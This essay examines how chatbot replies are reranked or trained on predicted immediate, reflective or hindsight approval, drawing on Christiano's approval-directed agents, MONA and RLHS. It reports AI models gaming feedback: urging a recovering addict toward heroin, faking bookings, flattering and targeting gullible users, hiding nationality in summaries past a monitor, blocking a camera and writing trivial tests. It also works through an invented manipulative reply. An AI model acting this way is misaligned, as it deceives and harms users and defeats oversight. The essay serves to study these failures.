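# Choosing AI responses by predicted reflection or hindsight instead of immediate reaction

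## Reranking replies and what they can be scored on

Reranking is a method for choosing which reply an AI chatbot shows its user. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time the model runs. In reranking, the system generates several candidate replies, a scorer gives each one a number, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Engineers also call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates.

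Some chatbot companies have scored replies by the user's predicted immediate reaction, such as a thumbs up or a longer conversation. Two proposed replacements are to predict what the user would endorse after reflection, or how the user would rate the reply after seeing its consequences. With either one, a reply can change the person who will later judge it, so the score might favour replies that influence that judgement.

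### How reranking works

With N set to 4, the procedure runs like this:

1. The generator, an ordinary chat model, takes in the conversation and produces four replies independently of one another.
2. The scorer takes in the conversation plus one reply and outputs a number. It runs once for each reply.
3. The system shows the user the top-scoring reply and discards the other three.

If x is the conversation, y₁ to y₄ are the candidate replies and r is the scorer, the user sees y* = argmaxᵢ r(x, yᵢ), the candidate with the highest score.

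Reranking leaves the generator's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a similar scorer but changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, describes the scorer in best-of-N as a reranker rather than a training objective. A company can therefore add reranking to almost any model, or swap the scorer, without retraining the generator. However, it has to generate N replies for every one it shows. Reranking also can only choose among replies that the generator already produces, so if all four drafts are bad, the user gets whichever bad draft scores highest.

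The quality of the chosen reply therefore depends heavily on the scorer. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the candidates is very good, but also that one gets an undeservedly high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, which is called reward hacking. Theorists have criticised best-of-N on this ground. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends it, proving that under minimal conditions on the generator and the scorer, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, a measure based on comparing replies in pairs. The proof does not settle whose preference the comparison should record, or at what moment.

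### A chatbot served by reranking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early large deployment by Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company generated replies with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which it had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. It scored the replies with a smaller model built on GPT-2 and trained on 50 million partial conversations from the app's logs. The logs also provided free labels, since a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting, or if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. For each turn, the system generated four candidate replies and showed the user the one with the highest score.

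Reranking worked by the company's measure. It increased average conversation length by up to 70% over the same chatbot without a scorer. In a thirty-day test on new users, a scorer that predicted whether users would keep chatting and not request another reply raised day-30 retention by 30.3%.

In the same test, two scorers that predicted different immediate reactions, both taken from the same logs, led to noticeably different products. The one that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. The one that predicted only whether the user would leave the reply alone lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

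Increasing the number of candidate replies from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by about a further 13.6%, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with four, partly to limit computation and partly because one extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. They measured only engagement, not whether the longer conversations benefited users.

### From picking replies to training on them

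Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both the generator and the scorer on new conversations, in what they called a "data fly-wheel". Meta has since built similar systems, which show how easily reranking turns into training.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scorer to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then drew four candidates per prompt, picked the best and used the picks to update the generator. Separate scorers for helpfulness and safety also guided the updates. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in live tests, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts also led to repeated sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends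 warmly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loop for the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline generates several candidate replies to each real user prompt and, if the top-scoring one clears a threshold, adds it to the data for fine-tuning the next version. The ranking relies partly on predictions of whether the user will continue within ten minutes and whether they will give a thumbs up. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after launch raised engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it when they did).

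Meta's team decided not to use those two predictions as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs up learns to associate them with flattery. The team judged that the predictions did less damage as one input to a ranking. Even their main scorer, trained mostly on annotators' preferences, could mislead. It rated version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test.

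A flaw in any of the scores described below can spread beyond the reranker. Once the reranker's picks are used for fine-tuning, the generator learns to produce the kinds of replies the scorer favoured, even without reranking.

### Three scores

Each of the scores below is a prediction, since the system has to choose before the user has seen anything.

*Predicted immediate reaction* is an estimate of how the user will respond on the spot, such as with a rating, a heart or another message. The logs of any popular chatbot can be used as training data.

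*Predicted reflective endorsement* estimates whether the user would approve of the reply after thinking it over with enough time and information. This approval doesn't require anything to have happened since the reply. For example, a person who ignored some advice can reread it a week later and see that it was sound.

A *predicted hindsight rating* estimates how the user would rate the reply after acting on it and seeing the result. Such a rating depends more on learning what happened than on reflection. Someone who bought a television because a chatbot recommended it doesn't need to reflect for long after finding that the television lacks the promised resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) approximates these ratings by simulating the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before they rate the reply.

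The two slower scores are much harder to build. Few users come back to rate last month's advice, so someone has to ask them or use a model to predict their ratings. Han and colleagues caution that even in ordinary engagement data, very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than a heart reaction to a message.

"What the user would think later" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the user after they have read and absorbed the reply, or to the user as they would have been had the reply not influenced them, who can be called the unaffected judge. For most replies the two agree, so it doesn't matter which one the scorer is predicting.

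### The message to the sister

They disagree in this invented case. A user is furious with their sister and asks a chatbot for help with an angry message. The generator produces three candidates. Reply A drafts the message, reply B suggests waiting a day, and reply C persuades the user that the sister has been hostile since childhood and then drafts the message. The scores, out of 10, are also invented.

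| Candidate reply | Immediate reaction | User's actual later verdict | Verdict of the unaffected judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts the message | **9** | 3 | 3 |
| B: suggests waiting a day | 5 | 7 | **7** |
| C: persuades, then drafts | 7 | **8** | 2 |

The highest-scoring reply is different in each column. Choosing by immediate reaction gives the user reply A, which is exactly what they asked for. They send the message, regret it, and later give the reply a 3. The unaffected judge also gives it a 3, because A didn't change the user's opinion of the sister. Reply B irritates the user at first but later seems wise to both the user and the unaffected judge.

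Reply C, the one that matters for everything that follows, gets an 8 from the user and a 2 from the person who never heard the story. The user looks back with a new belief about the sister, and so thinks the quarrel was overdue and only the chatbot was honest enough to admit it. The person who never heard the story sees a relationship ruined by a false account of it.

A scorer built to predict the user's later verdict makes no error in choosing C, because C's later verdict of 8 is the highest in the column. A better predictor would pick C more reliably. This differs from ordinary reward hacking, where the high score is an error that more data might correct.

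The persuasion in the example lasts by assumption. The numbers in the table are not evidence of how often real persuasion lasts, which is an empirical question.

### Incentive and selection pressure

In plain reranking, no part of the system needs to have aimed at making the user fall out with their sister. The generator produced C as one of three random draws, without any information about how the scorer works. Training rewarded the scorer for accurate predictions and gave it no extra reward when users changed their minds. The last step only compares three numbers. Still, across many conversations, users will see more replies like C than the generator alone would have shown them. This effect is called selection pressure, which means that a choice rule favours replies with some property, whether or not any part of the system aims at that property.

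A system has an incentive to influence the user when doing so would better serve the objective it is being optimised for. A model being trained with the user's later approval as its reward has this incentive, because changing the user is one way to get the reward.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a system meant to predict people can end up changing them. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its audience into people who are easier to predict. In the paper's terms, the incentive to change the audience is *present* whenever doing so would raise performance. It is *hidden* if the recommender behaves as though the incentive did not exist, *revealed* if the recommender would exploit it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the recommender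 actually does exploit it.

In their experiments, simple learners mostly did not take the bad route. Then the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. The loop had no model of users and selected learners only by their results, using the same performance measure as before. With the loop added, many learners took the bad route, and in a simulated news feed the users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further.

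Reranking does the same with replies. While the generator's weights stay fixed, reranking affects only which reply is chosen. When the chosen replies become training data, as at Meta, training can reveal the incentive to the generator. The distinction also affects where a developer should look for problems, because an audit could find no manipulative aims in the generator while the reranker kept selecting replies like C.

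Influence isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues point out that no incentive to change people's preferences is different from an incentive to preserve them, and that the former is often better because good arguments and evidence also change preferences. Reply B may well change the user's mind about the sister by leaving time for the anger to pass.

### Why look past the immediate reaction

The main reason to accept those complications is that immediate reactions are often wrong about what helps people, and wrong in a consistent direction.

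*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which people considered interpersonal conflicts and read replies from either a sycophantic model (one that flatters and agrees) or a non-sycophantic one. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the study with hypothetical chats and by 10% in the one with live chats. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The studies measured stated intentions and did not follow up on whether participants apologised. Still, a scorer trained on the participants' ratings would have favoured the replies that left them less willing to repair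 the conflict.

Optimising for immediate ratings widens the gap between satisfaction and real benefit. When Liang and colleagues trained a simulated shopping assistant this way, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their choices fell.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what such training can produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence. In the second, a user wants to book something, but the booking tool always fails, and only the chatbot can see the error. In the third, a user is unsure about trying something harmful, and in the fourth, a user asks political questions.

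Other language models played the users. A forum post of the same title describes the procedure. In each round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, and a model playing the user rated them on a ten-point scale. The top sixteenth received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. The researchers then updated the chatbot using a standard fine-tuning method for unpaired good and bad examples.

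Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot told a recovering addict that a small hit of heroin before an important evening was a great idea. The booking assistant reported bookings that did not exist. In political conversations, the chatbot came to agree with users however extreme their views were.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is not very realistic for therapy conversations. So the researchers made most users sensible and left a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes hinted that the gameable users were gullible and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave badly with them while behaving properly with everyone else. Given the same message from a chef who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, it praised the independent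 version for facing his anger and told the gullible version that the staff and the wife were to blame. The post suggests that the absolute number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, which would put any product with millions of users at risk.

Adding safety examples as a remedy made little difference to the behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour, since the trained model in the 2% condition scored about the same as the untouched one.

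The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could enter the training data. This helped in places but failed in both the therapy and booking conversations. In the therapy conversations, the vetoes were mostly correct, and by the end they covered nearly everything the chatbot produced. The chatbot still became harmful, because the slightly worse of the remaining mild conversations had higher ratings, and training reinforced that trend. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini did not veto. For example, when a user wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be.

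The users in this study were all simulated, and in some conditions the researchers had set them up to reward bad replies. The models were small ones from 2024, although the 2024 preprint found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's, but they only suggest a possible connection and do not test it. The study also concerns repeated training, so a plain reranker with fixed weights could not drift in this way.

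The way the behaviour arose does carry over. The starting model was almost entirely well behaved, and the method could find better-rated replies only by random sampling. Repeatedly keeping the top-rated sixteenth of those samples was enough to produce the behaviour.

In the booking case, a slower score would count against a false confirmation if it were collected after the traveller reached the hotel and discovered the error. But a user who has been talked out of the trip never reaches the hotel, and may approve of the advice in hindsight.

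## The view that each reply should be scored by considered approval

An older proposal from AI safety research is to judge the reply itself carefully, without waiting to see its results. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, suggested that an AI system should take whichever action its human overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. He had in mind AI agents in general, including ones much more capable than people, but the procedure is very close to reranking.

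### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the reference site Arbital, describes an AI agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such a system an approval-directed agent. His companion essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, states the rule formally as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is how good the operator would consider a to be on reflection.

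Arthur usually predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking him for them. The prediction can therefore assume that Hugh has far more time and help than he really does, including assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. In the simplest version, Arthur can consult a model that answers questions in English. For each action on the list, Arthur asks the model what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

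Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which takes the actions it expects will achieve some goal of its own. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, whereas an approval-directed one plays the moves that Hugh would think good after studying them. If Hugh is bad at chess, it will lose games. Christiano accepts this limit. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good each decision can be.

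The ratings also have to allow for what Arthur doesn't know. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends two fixes, preferably together. Hugh can rate what was sensible given Arthur's information, and he can make his ratings reflect how bad each result would be. With invented ratings of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing averages 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. A chatbot scorer trained on thumbs up and thumbs down has the same fault as Hugh's first ratings, because a mistake gets the same thumbs down as one a hundred times worse.

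### Why judge single actions

Christiano favors considered approval in large part because the judge has to know so little. To give an AI a goal, by contrast, someone has to say what makes a whole future good, perhaps over billions of years and in societies that would look very alien today. He thinks nobody could judge that without first becoming radically wiser.

Judging one action is a more modest task. In Christiano's example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the AI, a judge only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, even if longer reflection might reveal where it is. The judge therefore needs only the AI's evidence and thinking time. People can do this kind of reflection with help from AI systems, and developers can train on their verdicts. On Arbital, Christiano suggests sessions of about a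 week, though he considers it a big open question whether that would leave a person well enough informed.

Short reflection is also safer for the judge, because long reflection can change the person doing it even when nobody is trying to influence them. Someone who thought about a question for years might end up with different priorities or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers to ask what a person would say after a few hours at their own desk under normal conditions.

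He also expects mistakes in V to be easier to recover from than mistakes in a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because correction would interfere with the goal, but Arthur will change its own reasoning methods, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. In a third essay, on Arbital, Christiano compares the possible readings of human preferences to a landscape, where a huge crater of good-enough readings surrounds the right one. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the right reading.

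The remaining reason, and the one most relevant to chatbots, is that people don't approve of being manipulated, and an AI needs only a crude model of its user to predict that. Christiano gives the extreme example of an AI that considers dismantling its user's brain to learn the user's preferences more accurately. The plan would produce excellent data, but it scores badly because the user would reject it.

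### Which human does the judging

That last argument works only if the human judges the plan before it has affected them. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski compared approval-directed agents with an earlier fix for a simpler problem. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the brain's principles might be made safe, extended the comparison in 2026 into four cases:

| Evaluator | The agent seeks a high evaluation later | The evaluator scores the plan now |
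|---|---|---|
| A utility function, which is software that assigns a number to outcomes | The agent edits the function so that it outputs high numbers | The unedited function gives "edit the function" a low score |
| A human | The agent deceives or brainwashes the human | The human, not yet brainwashed, gives "brainwash the human" a low score |

An agent is wireheading when it takes control of the signal that is supposed to evaluate it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading when the evaluator is software and the hard problem when the evaluator is a human. The remedy in both cases is for the agent to choose among plans using the evaluator as it is now, instead of trying to maximise what the evaluator will output in the future.

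In the angry-message example, a scorer that predicts the user's actual later verdict, and so picks reply C, falls in the bottom-left cell of this table. Approval-direction is meant to put the scorer in the bottom-right cell.

In one version of Christiano's proposal, Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh sometimes enters a rating after Arthur acts. Christiano writes on Arbital that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate those ratings and would simply take the action with the highest predicted one. But he adds that what Hugh does in the future depends on what Arthur does now. If so, an action can earn a higher predicted rating by changing Hugh. Calling a system "approval-directed" doesn't rule this out, because it depends on which version of Hugh the system predicts.

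Byrnes thinks that people already show the better pattern when they act out of pride. He imagines Alex, who takes pride in being honest because someone he greatly admires prizes honesty. Alex would love that person's approval and could get it by tricking them into believing he is honest, a trick that might work perfectly. But the plan disgusts him as soon as he thinks of it, because he imagines how his hero would judge it now, with full knowledge of the deception. This imagined judgment discourages Alex from deceiving the real person. Byrnes hypothesizes that the feeling comes from an innate reward for approval in the human brain. He allows that Alex might still go through with the trick if other motives outweighed his disgust.

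The analogy shows that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time. Byrnes leaves open whether anyone can build an AI that does so reliably, and he sees two obstacles, both of which Demski had raised.

1. A real human can't inspect every plan. An AI may evaluate billions of them, in terms that no person could read, so it needs a learned stand-in for the human, and the stand-in may come apart from the person it imitates.
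2. The stand-in understands only what the human understands. If an AI that is inventing new technology considers an idea from a branch of physics that its overseer has never heard of, the overseer's approval is no guide.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pressed the first point by asking what feedback would correct an imagined approver that drifts away from what is actually good. Unlike a living mentor, who can object, an imagined one approves of whatever the person imagines it would. Dai also doubted that the human example applies to subjects like philosophy and long-term strategy, where he thought people mainly seek the approval of other living people. Byrnes answered that he was studying how such a motive can exist at all and had no plan for building it into an AI, which leaves the question about feedback unanswered. A chatbot company is somewhat better placed, because it can ask real users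 for considered judgements and compare them with the predictions.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Christiano concedes that training an agent on human ratings of its proposed actions may produce proposals so heavily optimised that merely viewing one distorts the rater's judgement. This may be the most serious weakness of the approach, and he notes on Arbital that some researchers consider it a deal-breaker. He thinks approval-direction at least narrows the danger, because the incentive to distort judgement operates only when a human looks at a proposal, not when the agent carries it out.

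In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner turned the worry into a general objection. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things she would evaluate as working hard. A son with the second motivation does best by finding whatever his model of her mistakenly rates highest. Turner argues that any agent built to get the highest possible grade is in the same position, since an error in its favour can raise its grade as much as real merit can.

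On this view, an agent will look for plans that its grader overrates, even if the grader is wiser or purely hypothetical. An agent that maximises how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it has no physical Einstein to tamper with, but it still looks for the plan he would most overrate. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an agent as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the agent. He expected the problem to be minor when the agent has only a few simple actions to choose from, and serious once an action can be something like three paragraphs of English, which is often about the length of a chatbot reply.

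Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Turner's alternative is also vulnerable to small errors. The mother might get it slightly wrong when she instils the love of hard work. Her son might then come to value challenge for its own sake, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors. Turner held that slightly wrong values do much less damage than a slightly wrong grader under heavy search, and the two did not reach agreement.

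Christiano's own remedy is to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. Arthur would take each internal step because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for holes in his ratings. A reader of the essay objected that this only moves the errors down one level. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. It included a concession that matters for reranking: even if a dumb process makes the proposals, a long enough search will find some that Hugh misjudges.

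Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, doubted the crater argument. According to Christiano's account on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict what humans approve of might learn the rule that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get utility slightly wrong. It could then conclude that they would approve of something that kills them. Christiano replies that a person would find this prediction comically bad, and he expects a competent predictor to notice that it is at least doubtful.

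Ryan Carey, another researcher in the same discussion, pointed out that the answer depends on how the system finds its actions. If it draws them from roughly the range of things people do, most actions near a good one are probably good too, but if it searches freely for the action with the highest predicted approval, it may land on a strange one that no one foresaw and for which the prediction is wrong. This seems the most useful of these exchanges for a reranker, which samples replies first and then picks the highest-scoring one from that sample.

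### MONA

For years the discussion was almost entirely theoretical. Then Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), with Shah as senior author, turned a version of the idea into a training method and tested it. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is intended to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through several steps that work only in combination. For example, an early step might weaken the test that the agent will face later.

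Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step i it maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later ones. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an approval score:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here A is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent is trained to optimise only the current step, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer's approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

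The team compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary training the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests that it had not seen.
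- **Loan decisions.** The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way beat that ceiling by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor almost never caught. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.
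- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera with a box and score twice. The MONA agent did not. It also unlearned the trick when the researchers started it from a policy that always cheated.

In the two language-model settings, both methods received the same rewards. They differed only in whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards, so better supervision can't explain the result.

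A variation of the loan task produced the finding most relevant to scoring replies. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score, instead of having a model rate the summary directly. Reward hacking returned, although the agent was still optimising only one step ahead. Once approval depended on what the copy did after reading the summary, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the rewarded decision.

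Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The overseer's own prediction of whether a step will help is among the safest. A prediction market is less safe, because traders might spot the hidden signal in a summary and forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve a trick without understanding it. Approval based on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and approval based on real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. For these reasons, they object to the hindsight feedback proposed by Liang and colleagues.

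The drawback of this safety is that an agent trained with MONA will not learn a strategy, however good, that its overseer can't recognise as good. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could still mostly detect and patch.

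*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, suggests that MONA may lose more performance when approval is learned. In most of the original Camera Dropbox tests, the researchers computed approval from a policy already known to behave well. In their published results, which Heath used as a baseline, ordinary training ended with the agent cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best run also had no cheating, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

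The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or caused the cheating to return.

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, MONA also can't fix single-step reward hacking such as sycophancy, where one reply is enough to win the high rating. Standard RLHF on individual chatbot replies is already close to short-sighted optimisation of approval, and it still produces flattery.

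### From approved actions to reranked replies

In theory, a reranker is an approval-directed agent whose only actions are a few candidate replies. The scorer estimates V for each reply, and the reranker picks the one with the highest estimate. It also has some of MONA's short-sightedness, because it gives a reply no credit for making the next reply easier to approve of. But this protects the user only if the score doesn't depend on the reply's effects. If the scorer predicts what the user will think next week, the score also reflects how the reply affects the user during that week.

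The short list also weakens Turner's objection. He distinguishes between an agent that searches everywhere for the highest grade and someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the best, and plain reranking looks more like the second. With N candidates, the chance of showing a particular reply is at most N times the chance that the generator would write it in one attempt. With N = 4, a manipulative reply that turns up once in a million drafts reaches at most four users in a million. This limit gives little protection if the generator often drafts persuasive replies, and it loosens with each round of training the generator on the winning replies.

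Other parts of the proposal are lost when it is applied to a chatbot. Christiano's judge knows whatever the AI knows. To judge reply C that way, the user would need to know that its story about the sister is false. A scorer trained on the ratings of busy users predicts the verdicts of busy users, which is a much weaker standard than V. The user also loses the power to correct mistakes. Hugh can replace Arthur's methods when he sees a fault, but the company controls a chatbot's scorer, and the user can't inspect or change it. The chatbot can take the safe option of asking the user what they want only when one of the drafts is a question.

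The separation between evaluating an action and carrying it out is the hardest part of the proposal to apply to chatbots. Hugh can evaluate a description of driving across a bridge without anyone making the drive. But a chatbot's action is text for the user to read, so a user who reads reply C to judge it has already been exposed to any persuasion in it. Their rating may then reflect judgment that the reply has changed, rather than the judgment the proposal relied on.

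A developer could try to restore the separation by predicting how the user would react to a plain description of each reply. "This will convince you, without evidence, that your sister has been hostile since childhood" would probably score badly, for the same reason that "brainwash the human" does. But whoever writes the description has to notice that the evidence is missing, which is most of what it takes to detect manipulation. A furious user might also reject a fair description of reply B, such as "this will get you to wait until you are less angry".

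## The view that replies should be judged after simulated consequences

Someone who judges a reply before anyone acts on it has to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues at Princeton University think ordinary feedback goes wrong because the reply itself can influence this guess. For example, a chatbot that makes people too hopeful about the outcome gets high ratings from them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens once the user acts on the reply and shows the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. They released the first preprint in January 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 in *Findings of ACL*, a computational linguistics series.

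### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their model, a person talks with a chatbot until time k and then starts to act. Each later step t brings a reward r, which depends on the state of the world sₜ, the person's action aₜ and the person's preferences θ. Over N steps the person gets

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t = k to k + N

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. U is the hindsight value of what happened: how well things went, added up at the end.

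Nobody knows U when the reply arrives, so someone has to estimate it. Let EU(s, z) be the average U for a person who leaves the conversation in state of mind z while the world is in state s. There are two ways to use it:

- Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the person believes likely, b(s | z)
- Expected hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the world model considers likely, P(s | w)

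Here w is whatever information the world model has. The person's state of mind z affects the foresight value by determining both what the person does and what they expect to happen. The first effect is fine, since advice is supposed to change what people do, but the second lets a chatbot raise the foresight value by creating false hopes. z affects the hindsight value only through the person's actions, provided that w doesn't depend on the reply. When the world model is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

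An example with invented numbers shows how foresight and hindsight values can differ. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth +1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. An honest chatbot says that the shop has no 8K televisions, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that option A has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure, decides to buy it. The foresight value of the lie is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is higher than the honest reply's 0. If the world model gives option A a 10% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the lie is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, which is lower than the honest reply's 0.

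The truth also scores higher than the lie when the world model is rather inaccurate. If the model's estimate of the chance is 40%, the lie scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. A more persuasive lie that makes the customer 99% sure would raise the foresight value to 0.98 but leave the hindsight value at −0.20. The paper's central claim is that any errors in the world model don't depend on the reply, so the AI gains nothing by raising false expectations.

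The claim is limited because the world model can still be wrong. If it mistakenly put the chance at 60%, the lie would score +0.20 and win. The chatbot couldn't have created that error, but training could teach it to exploit it. For example, if the world model overrates a brand, a chatbot can earn higher scores by recommending that brand to everyone. Turner's objection to graders therefore still applies, but the exploitable errors are now in a model of the world instead of a model of the judge.

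### How much hindsight is enough

The paper's theorem is about a different problem, which is that any simulation has to stop somewhere. Suppose it stops after N steps. Each reward it leaves out lies between the lowest possible reward, r̲, and the highest, r̄. The discounts on those missing rewards, γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + …, add up to γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). So when someone compares two AI policies by their N-step results, the measured difference can be off from the true difference by at most

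γᴺ⁺¹(r̄ − r̲)/(1 − γ)

The theorem applies this bound to an evaluator who chooses between two courses of events. Liang and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational evaluator, who picks the better one with probability σ(β × gap). Here the gap is the difference in total reward, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator responds to the gap. With N steps of hindsight, the probability lies between σ(β(gap − bound)) and σ(β(gap + bound)). As N grows, the bound shrinks towards zero, and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who could see the entire future.

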